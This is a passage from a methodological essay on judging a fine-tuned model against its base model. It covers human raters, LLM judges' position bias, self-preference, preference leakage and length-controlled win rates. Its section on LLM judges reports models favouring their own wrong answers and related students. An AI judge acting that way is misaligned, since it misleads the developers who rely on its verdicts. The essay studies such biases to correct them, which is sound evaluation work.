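An evaluator who wants to know what users like should ask users, but judging correctness calls for people who know the subject. Miroyan and colleagues point out that only the person who wrote a question knows what they wanted from it. When three experts reviewed 100 of the users' votes, they agreed with the users 68% of the time, excluding ties.

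The evidence for using experts is fairly good but indirect. Wu and Aji's experts noticed far more than the crowd, though they had no special knowledge of the questions. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) reports that language models agreed with trained human coders more than crowd workers did, but the task was classifying texts, which is quite different from comparing answers. None of these studies compared specialists with non-specialists on answers from a fine-tuned model and its base model.

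A qualification test is better than relying on a worker's reputation. *LLMs as Span Annotators* (2025) recruited only native English speakers with approval rates above 99% to mark errors in generated text. It still gave all 230 of them a tutorial and a trial task, and invited only 50 to continue. Such tests show who can find errors when they know they are being tested, so the evaluator should keep checking during the main task.

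Judges also need time and sources. Wu and Aji made crowd workers wait 20 seconds before submitting a verdict, and their experts spent about two minutes on each comparison. That is enough time to read two short answers but hardly enough to research them. It would be better to pay judges by the hour, give them reference material and ask them for the source that settles each disputed fact. There is little direct evidence of how much this would help, though it seems obvious that it would. In Wen and colleagues' study, readers who had the passage and were offered a bonus for accuracy still approved many wrong answers, though the training behind those answers is in dispute.

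Software can do some of the checking. Findeis and colleagues gave language-model judges a tool that splits an answer into claims and looks each one up on the web. With a minimal prompt, GPT-4o chose the more accurate answer in 63% of pairs without the tool and 81% with it. With a detailed prompt, the tool raised that share only from 78% to 80%. The researchers did not give the tool to their human annotators, so we don't know whether it would help people.

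*JuICE* (2026), a benchmark of cultural and linguistic errors in models' answers, used 44 native speakers who had spent at least half their lives in the country concerned. They highlighted each error, explained it and rated how serious it was. Two language models then did the same, in part to find errors that the people had missed, and the human annotators reviewed everything the models had highlighted. This order makes sense because judges who see a model's suggestions at the start may stop looking for other errors.

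### Running the comparison

The evaluator should hide which model wrote which answer and randomize the order of the answers. The evidence for randomizing is stronger than the evidence for hiding the models' identities, since Wu and Aji found that experts and language models favor opposite positions. Randomizing doesn't remove a judge's position bias, but it keeps that bias from favoring one model on average. A language-model judge can compare the same pair in both orders, but a person would remember the first round, so a second person should judge the reversed pair.

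None of these studies tested whether hiding the models' names changes the votes. Hiding them is easy, but when there are only two models, a judge may learn to tell them apart after a dozen pairs, for example because one always writes bullet points and ends by offering further help. Giving each person only a few pairs reduces this problem. Wu and Aji allowed at most 20 judgments per crowd worker, though mainly to get a wider range of people.

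Judges should then say whether each answer is correct before they say which one they prefer, because general impressions affect judgments of accuracy. Hosking and colleagues included some answers that a model had written for a completely different request. Raters correctly scored these lower more than 97% of the time. But the people marking errors also reported more factual errors in them, although being off topic doesn't make an answer's facts less true.

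The evidence that it helps to mark errors before giving an overall rating is weaker than it looks. Hosking and colleagues found that overall ratings matched the error marks more closely when people had marked errors first, and they attribute this to the marking. However, in that condition the same person gave both the marks and the rating, while in the other condition they came from different people. One person's judgments would probably match each other better than two people's, whatever the order.

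Asking about accuracy separately doesn't solve the problem by itself. When Wu and Aji asked only about accuracy, crowd workers rated short correct answers (963 points) only slightly above short answers with major errors (955), and rated long correct answers much higher (1056). Experts still rated long answers with several minor errors (1044) about the same as short correct ones (1040). Only GPT-4 clearly improved. It rated those flawed long answers above the short correct ones overall, but well below them on accuracy.

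A question that makes judges check a specific fact may work better than "Which answer is more accurate?", which they can answer from an impression. For example, they could be asked what boiling point each answer gives and what a reference table lists. For long answers, judges can highlight each error and explain what is wrong, as the *JuICE* annotators did. Ideally, they would mark each answer without seeing the other.

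It also helps to record judges' reasons and confidence. A judge who calls an answer "more thorough" gives weaker evidence that it is correct than one who names a mistake in the other answer, and a checker can verify the mistake. Hosking and colleagues doubt that such explanations fully reveal people's biases, since a judge swayed by a confident tone will rarely say so. None of these researchers tested whether more confident judges were right more often. An evaluator can test this by comparing judges' confidence with their accuracy on pairs where the right answer is known.

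### Measuring what the judges miss

To create pairs in which only one answer is right, the evaluator takes questions that both models answered correctly, changes a fact in one of the two answers, and mixes these pairs in with the real ones. When the base model's answer is altered, the share of judges who choose the fine-tune estimates *h* from the first section's formula, the chance of picking the fine-tune when it alone is right. When the fine-tune's answer is altered, the same share estimates *f*, the chance of picking the fine-tune when only the base model is right. Unaltered pairs in which both answers are right give an estimate of *s*, the judges' lean in that case.

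These rates can in principle correct a win rate. If *s* lies halfway between *h* and *f*, and the judges lean the same way when both answers are wrong, the formula reduces to

accuracy gain = 2(W − s)/(h − f)

With h = 0.80, f = 0.40 and s = 0.60, a win rate of 61% implies a gain of only 5 points. But the estimate is very sensitive to s. If s comes from 100 judgments, its 95% margin of error is about 10 points, which alone makes the gain uncertain by about 48 points either way. Even with 1,000 judgments, the gain is uncertain by 15 points either way.

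Planted errors are better for testing whether judges notice errors at all, and whether they miss more of them in the fine-tune's style. If judges do miss more in that style, the evaluator should not infer accuracy from their votes. The planted errors have to resemble the models' real ones. An implausible figure, such as ten cups of coffee a day, is easier to catch than a date that is wrong by two years, and an altered fact may clash with the rest of a correct answer where a model's own mistake would not.

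Finally, the evaluator should have several people judge some of the same pairs, and report how much they agree and how ties were counted. Wu and Aji cite an earlier study in which language models and crowd workers agreed about 80% of the time when ties and inconsistent verdicts were excluded, but only about 60% when they were included. In Wu and Aji's own study, crowd workers and experts had a Cohen's kappa of 0.08, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

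Judges can agree closely and still be wrong. If 5% of answers contain an error, two people who never mark any will agree perfectly. Similar error counts can also hide disagreement. In *Real-World Summarization* (2025), two annotators marked 176 and 154 errors in the same set of longer summaries, but they mostly highlighted different passages. Their overlap scored 0.20 to 0.34 out of 1, depending on how strictly the researchers matched the highlights.

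## Using language models as judges

A language model can compare thousands of pairs of answers cheaply, and it may have more knowledge than a crowd worker, as GPT-4 did in Wu and Aji's experiment. But it may also be related to the models it judges, or be one of them, which creates biases that human judges don't have.

### From prompt to verdict

The evaluator gives the judge a prompt containing the question, the two answers under neutral labels, and an instruction to compare them impartially. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, asked judges for one of three verdicts: the first answer is better, the second is better, or the two are about equally good. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, instead told judges to reply with only the letter A or B, and recorded the probability of each letter. Suppose a judge gives A a probability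 of 0.48 and B 0.32, with the rest going to other words. Dividing A's 0.48 by the combined 0.80 gives A a 60% chance of winning.

The same judge probabilities can produce very different win rates, depending on how they are combined. Suppose a judge prefers the fine-tune with probability 0.55 on every question. Averaging the probabilities gives a win rate of 55%, but counting the answer with the higher probability as the winner of each question, as Chen, Wang and colleagues did, gives 100%. They point out that the two methods nearly agree when the probabilities are close to 0 or 1. But a fine-tune and its base model may write similar answers, in which case many probabilities will be close to 0.5. The evaluator should therefore say which method produced the win rate.

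The judge's prompt should not name the models being compared. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) reports that labelling an answer with an author biases the verdict. The direction of the bias is hard to predict. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *UDA*, cite earlier work in which showing real names made large models favour their own answers less and small models favour theirs more.

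### Order effects

Many judges favour the answer in a particular position, either first or second. Chen, Wang and colleagues tested three commercial models (Claude 3.5 Haiku, Qwen-Plus and GLM-4-Plus), and each changed its verdict on more than 45% of pairs when the answers switched places. Newer judges may be steadier, but an evaluator can easily check by having the judge compare every pair in both orders.

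The two verdicts then need combining. Chen, Wei and colleagues use a simple rule:

| Verdict in the first order | Verdict in the reversed order | Combined verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tune | Fine-tune | Fine-tune |
| Fine-tune | Tie | Fine-tune |
| Fine-tune | Base model | Tie |
| Tie | Tie | Tie |

The same rule applies with the two models exchanged, regardless of which order came first. If the judge's probabilities are available, an evaluator can instead average them over both orders. The two methods sometimes give different results. If a judge gives the fine-tune a 0.9 probability of winning when its answer comes first and 0.3 when it comes second, the average is 0.6 and the fine-tune wins, but under the rule in the table the result is a tie.

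When a judge chooses by position, swapping the order of the answers can't reveal which one is better. If 45% of pairs end in a tie for this reason, and ties count as half a win, the win rate must fall between 22.5% and 77.5%, however good or bad the answers are.

The tie rule also matters more when there are many such ties. Claude 3.5 Haiku, judging its own answers against those of Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, consistently chose itself on 51.8% of pairs and its opponent on 1.8%. Its win rate is 96.6% without the ties and 75% with ties as half-wins. Chen, Wang and colleagues compare the 96.6% with the 88% that a panel of other judges gave Claude, and cautiously suggest self-preference. However, the pairs on which Claude was consistent were probably the clearer ones, so leaving out the rest may explain the whole gap. An evaluator should publish the share of verdicts that changed with the order,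 so that readers can see how much of the win rate comes from consistent verdicts.

### Self-preference

Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, had language models judge news summaries. According to Chen, Wei and colleagues, the study found that models better at recognizing their own text preferred it more strongly. This suggested that models favour their own text because they recognize it. But summaries have no answer key, so a model that chose its own summary may have written the better one.

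Chen, Wei and colleagues therefore used questions with known answers. Eleven judges from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and Gemma 2 families compared their own answers with those of seven other models on MATH500 (500 mathematics problems), MMLU and a set of programming tasks. The researchers measured bias on discordant pairs.

When the largest Qwen judge, with 72 billion parameters, chose its own answer on MATH500 pairs where only one answer was correct, its choice was right 96.6% of the time. But when its own answer was wrong and the other model's was right, it still chose its own 86% of the time on MATH500 and 73% of the time on MMLU.

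The two results are compatible because they are shares of different totals. Suppose only the judge is right on 1,250 questions, and it picks its own answer on 1,210 of them. Only the other model is right on another 50 questions, and the judge picks its own answer on 43 of those. The judge has then picked its own answer 1,253 times and been correct in 1,210 of them, or 96.6%, even though it also picked its own answer on 86% of the questions where only the other model was right.

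The 86% figure is the more worrying one for anyone who uses the base model to judge its own fine-tune. Fine-tuning helped on the questions where the base model is wrong and the fine-tune is right. A base model with this tendency would prefer the fine-tune's answer on at most 14% of those questions, but would prefer its own on nearly all the questions where fine-tuning had introduced an error. If the fine-tune alone is right on 10% of questions, the base model alone is right on 4%, and the judge splits the remaining pairs evenly, accuracy rises by 6 points but the fine-tune's win rate is only about 44.5%. This is an illustration, since the seven opponents in the experiment were not fine-tunes of the judge.

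### Favouritism or ignorance

A judge might choose its own wrong answer because it favours its own work, or because it does not know the right answer. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, separate the two with a control. They take a question that the judge got wrong and record how likely it is to choose its own answer over a correct one. They then replace the judge's answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question and ask again. The judge no longer has an answer of its own in the comparison, so only the difference between the two probabilities counts as self-preference:

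self-preference = P(chooses its own wrong answer) − P(chooses another model's wrong answer)

The following example uses four questions with invented probabilities. The correct answer competing against the wrong ones is the same throughout each row.

| Question | Chooses its own wrong answer | Chooses another model's wrong answer | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.65 | +0.05 |
| 2 | 0.55 | 0.60 | −0.05 |
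| 3 | 0.80 | 0.60 | +0.20 |
| 4 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.00 |
| Average | 0.60 | 0.55 | +0.05 |

Without the control, the judge seems to favor its own wrong answers 60% of the time. The control shows that it also favors another model's wrong answers 55% of the time, so self-preference explains at most 5 of those 60 points. Roytburg and colleagues then apply a paired t-test, which divides the average difference by its standard error. The result is about 0.9, far too small to rule out chance.

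They repeated four earlier studies in this way, with 16 models and 37,448 comparisons. On average, the judges' uncertainty explained 89.6% of the measured self-preference, and about half of the findings remained statistically significant. (The abstract applies the 89.6% to the findings that remained significant, but the results and conclusion support the reading given here.) In the repeat of the news-summary experiment, self-preference disappeared. GPT-4 was about 18 to 23 percentage points less likely to choose its own inferior summaries than other models' inferior ones. However, GPT-5 determined which summaries were inferior, and the two related models may favor similar summaries.

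Results varied widely between judges. Qwen2.5-72B chose its own wrong answers 62.0% of the time on MMLU, and 19.3 points of this remained after the control. On MATH500, 20.0 of 54.1 points remained, though only 20 questions were available. For Llama-3.1-8B on MMLU, only 0.3 of 35.5 points remained, which could easily be chance.

The control also changes an earlier conclusion about size. Chen, Wang and colleagues measured self-preference as the win rate a judge gives its own answers minus the win rate that a panel of three other models gives them. By this measure, larger judges were less biased. Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct scored 41.7 points and the 14-billion-parameter version 2.1. But a judge that picks at random gives its own answers a 50% win rate, so if the panel gives them 8%, the judge scores 42 points without any favouritism. The results of Roytburg and colleagues on the same AlpacaEval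 material suggest that roughly this happened.

| Judge (Qwen2.5-Instruct) | Chooses its own inferior answer | Points left after the control |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 49.8% | −0.2 |
| 1.5B | 48.7% | −0.4 |
| 3B | 41.4% | −2.3 |
| 7B | 37.6% | 4.9 |
| 14B | 24.9% | 9.2 |
| 32B | 22.3% | 11.9 |

The smallest judges were practically guessing. Larger judges made fewer mistakes, but a larger share of those mistakes came from favouring their own answers. "Inferior" here means that a panel of models ranked the answer lower, so the table doesn't directly measure truth.

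Chen, Wang and colleagues found self-preference in both pretrained and post-trained judges, so it does not come only from instruction training or RLHF. The pretrained Llama-3.1-8B scored 25.6 points for self-preference, and its instruction-trained version scored 0.2. Some of the pretrained model's score is probably due to poor judgment, since it had to learn the task from two examples in the prompt. Either way, it would be a bad choice to judge its own fine-tune.

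When a base model judges its own fine-tune, lack of knowledge can distort the result as much as favouritism towards its own writing. If it cannot recognize a correct answer, it will miss the fine-tune's improvements even if it is impartial. The cause matters mainly for choosing a remedy. An unrelated judge helps against favouritism, but it can only make up for the base model's lack of knowledge if it knows the subject or is given the correct answer.

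It is unclear how much reasoning helps. Chen, Wei and colleagues found that judges chose their own wrong answers less often when they reasoned before giving a verdict, and less often still when they were models trained to reason at length. Roytburg and colleagues, with their control in place, got mixed results from step-by-step reasoning, and Qwen judges seemed to favor their own answers more. Both findings could be right, because reasoning may help a judge find errors in anyone's answer without making it any stricter with its own answers.

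### Newer judges and a contrary result

Most of the judges in these experiments date from 2024 or earlier. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), eight models ranked one another's answers to medical questions. Each model ranked its own answer higher than the other judges did, by an average of 1.22 places out of eight. Even judges whose answers were among the weakest did this, so good answers alone cannot explain it. But a model that has learned something false will also favor an answer that repeats it, and comparing its ranking with other judges' rankings does not remove that effect.

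*MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) reports self-preference in all the judges tested on tasks combining images and text. It also reports signs of preference within a model family, with positive bias in 9 of 12 pairings of Qwen models judging one another.

Zhang and colleagues found that some judges underrate their own answers. On Arena-Hard, they compared each judge's rating of its own answers with other judges' ratings of the same answers. The differences ranged from −38% for GPT-4o to +90% for GLM-4-Flash. An evaluator therefore can't correct for self-preference by subtracting the same amount from every judge's ratings of itself.

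In an older experiment, the instructions made a large difference. For *LLMs are Biased Evaluators But Not Biased for Retrieval Augmented Generation*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2024) studied systems that look up passages and use them to answer a question. They gave GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 70B passages written by people and the models' own paraphrases, some with a false answer inserted. When asked to rate general quality from 1 to 5, both models scored their own false passages higher than true passages by people. When asked how suitable each passage was for answering the question, GPT-3.5 reversed its preference. On questions from Natural Questions, it gave the true human passages 3.27 and its own false ones 3.00. Llama still preferred its own false passages on those questions (3.31 against 2.90), but scored the two kinds equally on a second set.

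The researchers also had the models answer questions using two passages, a true one written by a person and a false one written by the model itself. The models' answers followed the true passage 67% to 81% of the time. When both passages were false, the answers followed the model's own passage in 63% to 68% of cases on Natural Questions.

The result is another reason to ask judges about a specific fact as well as for an overall impression. It also suggests that self-preference may be strongest when both answers are wrong. But these models are old, and using a passage to answer a question is a different task from judging two finished answers.

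### Preference for familiar text

A judge can favour its own writing without recognizing it. Perplexity measures how surprising a text is to a language model, and text that the model could easily have written has low perplexity. *Fairness or Fluency?* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier work by Wataoka and colleagues suggesting that judges prefer low-perplexity text in general, and that their preference for their own answers is one case of this. The same tendency could make a judge favour answers from related models and from models trained on the judge's own output.

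Familiarity is probably only part of the explanation. Zhou and colleagues tested whether it could account for judges' preference for answers in English. For one judge they examined in detail, the correlation between preference and the difference in log perplexity was only about −0.3 to −0.4, so perplexity accounts for roughly 9% to 16% of the variation in preference. The judge also favoured English over Chinese answers that were equally predictable to it. However, the study compared answers in different languages, and familiarity might explain more when two answers in the same language differ mainly in manner.

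Experiments that change the text or the training give the idea some support. Chen, Wang and colleagues had another model rewrite both answers in the same lively style, and raw Llama-3.1-8B's self-preference score fell from 18.7 to 7.2 points. Fine-tuning two different models on the same data also reduced each one's preference for its own answers.

A judge's preference for familiar text can also count against a fine-tuned model. *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets* (2025) reports that two Llama judges strongly preferred model-written summaries to human-written ones. Fine-tuning the judges on human-written text weakened this preference in the larger judge and eliminated it in the smaller one. If fine-tuning on human-written answers makes a model write more like a person, a judge without similar fine-tuning may rate it lower for that alone.

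### Preference leakage

Many developers fine-tune a small model on answers written by a large one and ask the large one to judge the result. The small model learns the large model's style as well as its content, so the judge may favour answers that resemble its own. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) named and measured this bias in *Preference Leakage*.

In one study, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answered the same 30,000 prompts. The researchers trained separate copies of two raw pretrained models, Mistral-7B and Qwen-2.5-14B, on each set of answers, producing three "students" of each pretrained model. They compared the students two at a time on Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval, with the large models as judges.

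Call the two large models in a comparison *i* and *j*, and let W(i, j) be the win rate that judge *j* gives to the student of *i*. The preference leakage score is the average of two fractions:

[W(i, i) − A(i, j)] / A(i, j) and [W(j, j) − A(j, i)] / A(j, i)

Here A(i, j) is the average of the win rates that the two judges give the student of *i*. If each judge gives its own student 60% and the other judge gives that student 40%, the average is 50% and the score is 10/50, or 20%. So when the students are evenly matched, a score of 20% means that each judge gives its own student a win rate about 10 percentage points above the average.

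| Student | Large models compared | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | GPT-4o and Gemini | 28.7% | 18.4% | 23.6% |
| Mistral-7B | GPT-4o and Llama | −1.5% | 1.4% | −0.1% |
| Mistral-7B | Llama and Gemini | 13.1% | 19.8% | 16.4% |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | GPT-4o and Gemini | 37.1% | 18.6% | 27.9% |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | GPT-4o and Llama | 1.0% | 2.3% | 1.7% |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | Llama and Gemini | 25.4% | 18.4% | 21.9% |

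All the large scores involve Gemini, but the score only measures how far the two judges disagree, not which of them is biased. If GPT-4o splits its votes evenly and Gemini gives its own student 74%, the score is about 25%, even though GPT-4o favours neither student. The near-zero scores for GPT-4o and Llama don't prove that these judges are neutral either. They may have similar tastes, in which case both could favour a student of either judge over a model that learned from neither.

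Li and colleagues varied the connection between the judge and the model that wrote the training data, using Mistral students and the GPT-4o and Gemini comparison.

| Connection between judge and data source | Average score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Data source had itself learned from the judge, same prompts | 19.3% |
| Data source had itself learned from the judge, new prompts | 22.3% |
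| Same family and series, such as GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series, such as GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2.8% |

The bias barely weakened when it passed through an intermediate model, so an evaluator who checks only the immediate source of the training data can miss it. It grew with the share of training answers that came from the large model, and Li and colleagues found no safe threshold. The training method also mattered. When the large models chose between answers for DPO but did not write them, the score was 5.2%. It was slightly negative when their answers appeared only as examples in the prompt. Leakage was lowest on mathematical questions and higher on open-ended ones, such as writing tasks.

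When asked to recognize their own students' answers, the judges did about as well as chance. But a small classifier trained to tell the three students apart did so 82.4% of the time. The students' writing evidently carries traces of its source, and a judge can respond to those traces without being able to identify whose student wrote the answer. Asking a judge whether it recognizes a model therefore doesn't test for leakage.

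### When the opponent is the base model

These experiments compared two fine-tunes, each with its own related judge. A base model that was not trained on the judge's text has no related judge, so the bias may entirely favor the fine-tune, though Li and colleagues did not test this inference. Suppose two models would each win 50% of comparisons under unrelated judges, and a related judge adds 12 points to its fine-tune's win rate. If both models are fine-tunes, the first wins 62% under its related judge and 38% under the other's, and averaging the two gives the correct 50%. If the second is a base model, the fine-tune still wins 62% under its related judge, but no judge favors the base model. Averaging in an unrelated judge lowers the win rate to 56%, which only halves the error.

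The judge's bias could be larger or smaller against a base model than it was in the experiments. A raw pretrained model's writing may be much less familiar to the judge than another fine-tuned model's answers, which could make the bias larger. An instruction-trained base model may already have learned from models related to the judge, which would cancel some of the fine-tuned model's advantage.

One test with current judges found no leakage, but it could easily have missed it. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) describes a dental hygiene coach for which developers trained Qwen3-8B and Granite-4.1-8B on data generated by Claude. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol then judged the answers. If Claude favoured models trained on its data, its verdicts should have become more generous relative to GPT's as the training data grew from 1,000 examples to the full set. No measure showed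 this pattern for both models. However, a model may pick up most of Claude's style from the first 1,000 examples, in which case the rest would add little.

The likely direction of the bias depends on which model the developer uses as the judge.

| Judge | Likely direction | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The base model itself | Towards the base model, especially where it is wrong | Good for self-judging in general, little on a model's own fine-tune |
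| Another model from the base model's family | Unclear, because it is related to both; perhaps towards the base model if training changed the fine-tune's style | Weak |
| The model that wrote the training answers | Towards the fine-tune | Good for contests between fine-tunes, inferred for a base model |
| The model that chose between answers for DPO | Towards the fine-tune, probably less strongly | One small comparison |

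More than one row can apply to the same judge. If a developer has an instruction-trained model write new training answers, fine-tunes it on them, and then uses the original model to judge the fine-tuned one, the judge is both the base model and the source of the data. Its two biases may partly cancel, but the developer can't assume they cancel exactly.

### Choosing and testing a judge

The first step is to record, for the base model, the fine-tune and each candidate judge, which pretrained model it came from, which models wrote its training answers, and which models chose between answers or acted as a reward model during its training. Many companies don't disclose this, in which case the entry should be "unknown". A judge from a different company may still be related to one of the models being judged, because it may have written some of that model's training data.

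The evaluator should choose at least two judges with no known connection to either model and report each judge's results separately. If the model that supplied the training data gives the fine-tuned model a 64% win rate and two unrelated judges give it 53% and 51%, the gap is more informative than the average of the three.

Unrelated judges still have to be competent in the subject. Chen, Wei and colleagues recommend checking how well a judge answers the test questions itself before trusting its verdicts. Across their 11 judges, accuracy in answering correlated with accuracy in judging at 0.71 to 0.90. The judges ranged from 3 to 72 billion parameters, and the relationship may be weaker among the best current models, which differ less from one another.

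A reference answer in the prompt can supply information the judge lacks, but the judge may still be biased. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* reports that providing references usually changed the amount of self-preference significantly, but judges showed the bias both with and without them. As with human judges, the question about correctness should come before the question about preference.

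The next test uses discordant pairs, in which the two models give real answers to a question with a known answer and only one is right. Suppose the evaluator collects 100 pairs in which only the fine-tune is right and 100 in which only the base model is right. A judge chooses the correct answer in 85 of the first group and 70 of the second, so it is 15 percentage points better at recognizing the fine-tune's correct answers than the base model's. The 95% margin of error on that gap is about 11 points, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance. The evaluator should also include pairs in which both answers are right, to measure how much the judge favors one model's style.

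The control used by Roytburg and colleagues can help explain such a gap. In the second group, the judge chose the fine-tune's wrong answer 30 times. The evaluator can replace those 100 wrong answers with wrong answers from an unrelated model and rerun the comparison. If the judge still chooses the wrong answer about 30 times, it probably lacks the knowledge to judge these questions, and a reference answer may help. If it does so only 12 times, it favors something about the fine-tune's answers. The evaluator can then use an unrelated judge to check whether only the first judge has this preference. If both judges choose the same wrong answers, the fine-tune may simply write more convincing errors.

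Changing the judge's prompt is unlikely to remove leakage. Li and colleagues tested remedies on pairs of answers where people had already chosen a winner and one answer came from a model related to GPT-4. They counted how often GPT-4 wrongly favoured its relative and subtracted how often it wrongly favoured the other model. The difference was 17.8 points without a remedy, 18.3 with a changed prompt and 15.6 with step-by-step reasoning. Adjusting the scores with a separate set of examples reduced it to 7.3, the lowest of the results. They call these findings preliminary, and the labels record human preference, not correctness.

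Using a panel of several judges evens out their individual biases but keeps any bias they share. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their own method, which adjusts each judge towards the group's consensus, has this limitation. A panel can also closely match people on the overall win rate while disagreeing with them about individual answers. When Chen, Wang and colleagues checked their three-model panel against people on 100 questions, the panel gave one model a win rate of 66% and the people gave it 63%, but the panel and the people chose the same winner on only 74 questions.

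## Separating length and formatting from content

Fine-tuning usually changes the length and layout of a model's answers, and even a competent, independent judge may be influenced by both. In the FLAME experiments, standard DPO made answers 64% longer and raised the win rate, while accuracy fell on two of three question sets. An evaluator can estimate how much of a win rate comes from length and layout by adjusting the votes statistically or by making the answers similar in form before anyone judges them.

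### Comparing the lengths

The first step is to publish the distribution of answer lengths for each model. An average alone can mislead, because a few answers that never end can raise it without affecting most comparisons. Headings, bullet points, bold phrases and tables are just as easy to count.

The evaluator then calculates the difference in length between the two answers to each question and reports the win rate separately for pairs in which the fine-tune's answer is longer, shorter or about equal in length. The evaluator should define "about equal", for example as within 10%, before seeing the votes. Here is an invented example with 1,000 questions.

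| Fine-tune's answer | Pairs | Wins for the fine-tune | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 words longer | 700 | 477 | 68.1% |
| Same length | 200 | 108 | 54.0% |
| 200 words shorter | 100 | 39 | 39.0% |
| All | 1,000 | 624 | 62.4% |

The fine-tune wins 62.4% of all comparisons but only 54% when the two responses are equally long. The 54% is based on 200 pairs, which gives a 95% margin of error of about 7 points, so the fine-tune may have no advantage at equal length.

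The three groups may also differ in the kinds of question they contain. Both models probably answer a request for a date in one line, while a request for advice leaves room for a longer answer. A low win rate at equal length could then mean that the fine-tune has little advantage on short factual questions, regardless of whether the judge prefers longer answers. Splitting the questions by type before comparing the groups reduces this problem.

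The training data can show where the extra length came from. *SP^2DPO* (2026) plots the difference in length between the preferred and rejected answers in its training pairs, and reports both raw and length-controlled win rates for the resulting models. If the preferred answers are mostly longer, DPO will probably teach the model to write more. Reward models can have the same effect. *RM-Bench* (2024) tested how often reward models chose a concise good answer over a wordy bad one. When AlpacaEval adjusted for length, win rates tended to rise more, or fall less, for models trained with the reward models that did well on this test.

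### The length-controlled win rate

The adjustment that Dubois and colleagues built for AlpacaEval is a logistic regression, which predicts the probability that the judge prefers the evaluated model *m* to the baseline *b* on instruction *x*:

q(m wins) = logistic( θ_m − θ_b + φ_m,b · tanh( (len(z_m) − len(z_b)) / std(len(z_m) − len(z_b)) ) + (ψ_m − ψ_b) · γ_x )

The logistic function turns any number into a probability. Zero becomes 50%, positive numbers become more than 50% and negative numbers less.

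The first term, θ_m − θ_b, is the difference in general strength between the two models. The second is the effect of length. It divides the difference in length between the answers z_m and z_b by the standard deviation of such differences. The tanh function flattens the result, so another 100 words matter less when an answer is already 500 words longer. The coefficient φ_m,b measures how strongly length affects the votes, and the regression estimates it separately for each evaluated model. In the third term, γ_x is the difficulty of the instruction for the baseline, and the ψ values allow a model to do relatively better or worse on difficult instructions.

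To get the length-controlled win rate, Dubois and colleagues set the length term to zero and average over the instructions:

length-controlled win rate = 100 · average of logistic( θ_m − θ_b + (ψ_m − ψ_b) · γ_x )

They publish no fitted coefficients, so these are invented to match the 1,000 questions above: θ_m − θ_b is 0.16 and φ_m,b is 0.66, with the instruction term left out. The differences in length have a standard deviation of 133 words, so a 200-word difference is 1.5 standard deviations, which tanh reduces to 0.91. Multiplying by 0.66 gives 0.60.

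| Fine-tune's answer | Sum inside the logistic function | Predicted win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 200 words longer | 0.16 + 0.60 = 0.76 | 68% |
| Same length | 0.16 | 54% |
| 200 words shorter | 0.16 − 0.60 = −0.44 | 39% |

Setting the length difference to zero for every question in the regression reduces the win rate from 62.4% to 54%. The win rate in the equal-length group is also 54%, but the regression uses all 1,000 pairs, which narrows the margin of error from about 7 points to about 4. This extra precision depends on length affecting preferences in the way the formula assumes.

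A developer with only two models and one comparison per question can't estimate γ_x, which AlpacaEval estimates from the results of more than 120 models on the same instructions. The developer can leave the term out, as here, or replace it with a term for the type of question.

On the real leaderboard, the adjustment lowered the win rate of a Mistral model fine-tuned with DPO, whose answers were 28% longer than the baseline's, from 34.9% to 30.0%. It raised the win rate of a version of GPT-4, whose answers were 44% shorter than the baseline's, from 15.8% to 30.2%. When the baseline model was asked for as much detail as possible, it scored 64.3% against itself before the adjustment and 51.6% after, close to an even split.

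The adjustment worked less evenly on other models. When Mixtral was told to give concise, standard or detailed answers, its raw win rate varied by 11 points and its length-controlled win rate by less than 1. For the version of GPT-4 with the short answers, the range shrank only from about 14 points to 12. Some of the remaining variation may reflect real differences in quality, since a model told to be concise may leave out something useful.

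Dubois and colleagues validated the method by comparing its ranking of 38 models with Chatbot Arena's. The rank correlation rose from 0.94 to 0.98, though with a p-value of 0.07 the improvement could be due to chance. They call the Arena a "silver standard" and acknowledge that its voters may overlook factuality. A higher correlation with the Arena therefore shows that the adjusted figure better predicts people's preferences, but not that it tracks correctness.

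D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions*, fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct in 20 ways and scored the results on length-controlled AlpacaEval and on MixEval-Hard, a set of questions with known answers. The method with the largest gain on AlpacaEval (7.6 points) gained at most 3.7 points on the June 2024 version of MixEval-Hard, while another gained 5.1 points on AlpacaEval and 7.7 on MixEval-Hard. A third method made answers about 10,000 characters longer on average and gained 1.9 points on AlpacaEval, but even its best checkpoint scored 6.5 points below the original model on the June version of MixEval-Hard. On the August version, its best checkpoint scored 1.7 points above the original. Such a large average increase in length probably includes answers that never ended, which checking the lengths would have revealed.

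### When the fine-tune is almost always longer

Estimating the win rate at equal length requires some pairs of responses that are roughly equal in length. Statisticians call this condition positivity. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues object that length-controlled AlpacaEval can violate it.

Suppose the fine-tuned model writes about 200 words more than the base model on every question and wins 65% of the time. It may be better, with a judge who doesn't care about length, in which case it would also win 65% at equal length. The models may instead be equally good, with a judge who likes long answers, and the win rate at equal length would be 50%. The fine-tuned model could even be worse but win because the judge strongly prefers long answers, and its win rate at equal length might then be 40%. All three explanations fit the votes equally well, and more votes of the same kind won't help choose between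 them.

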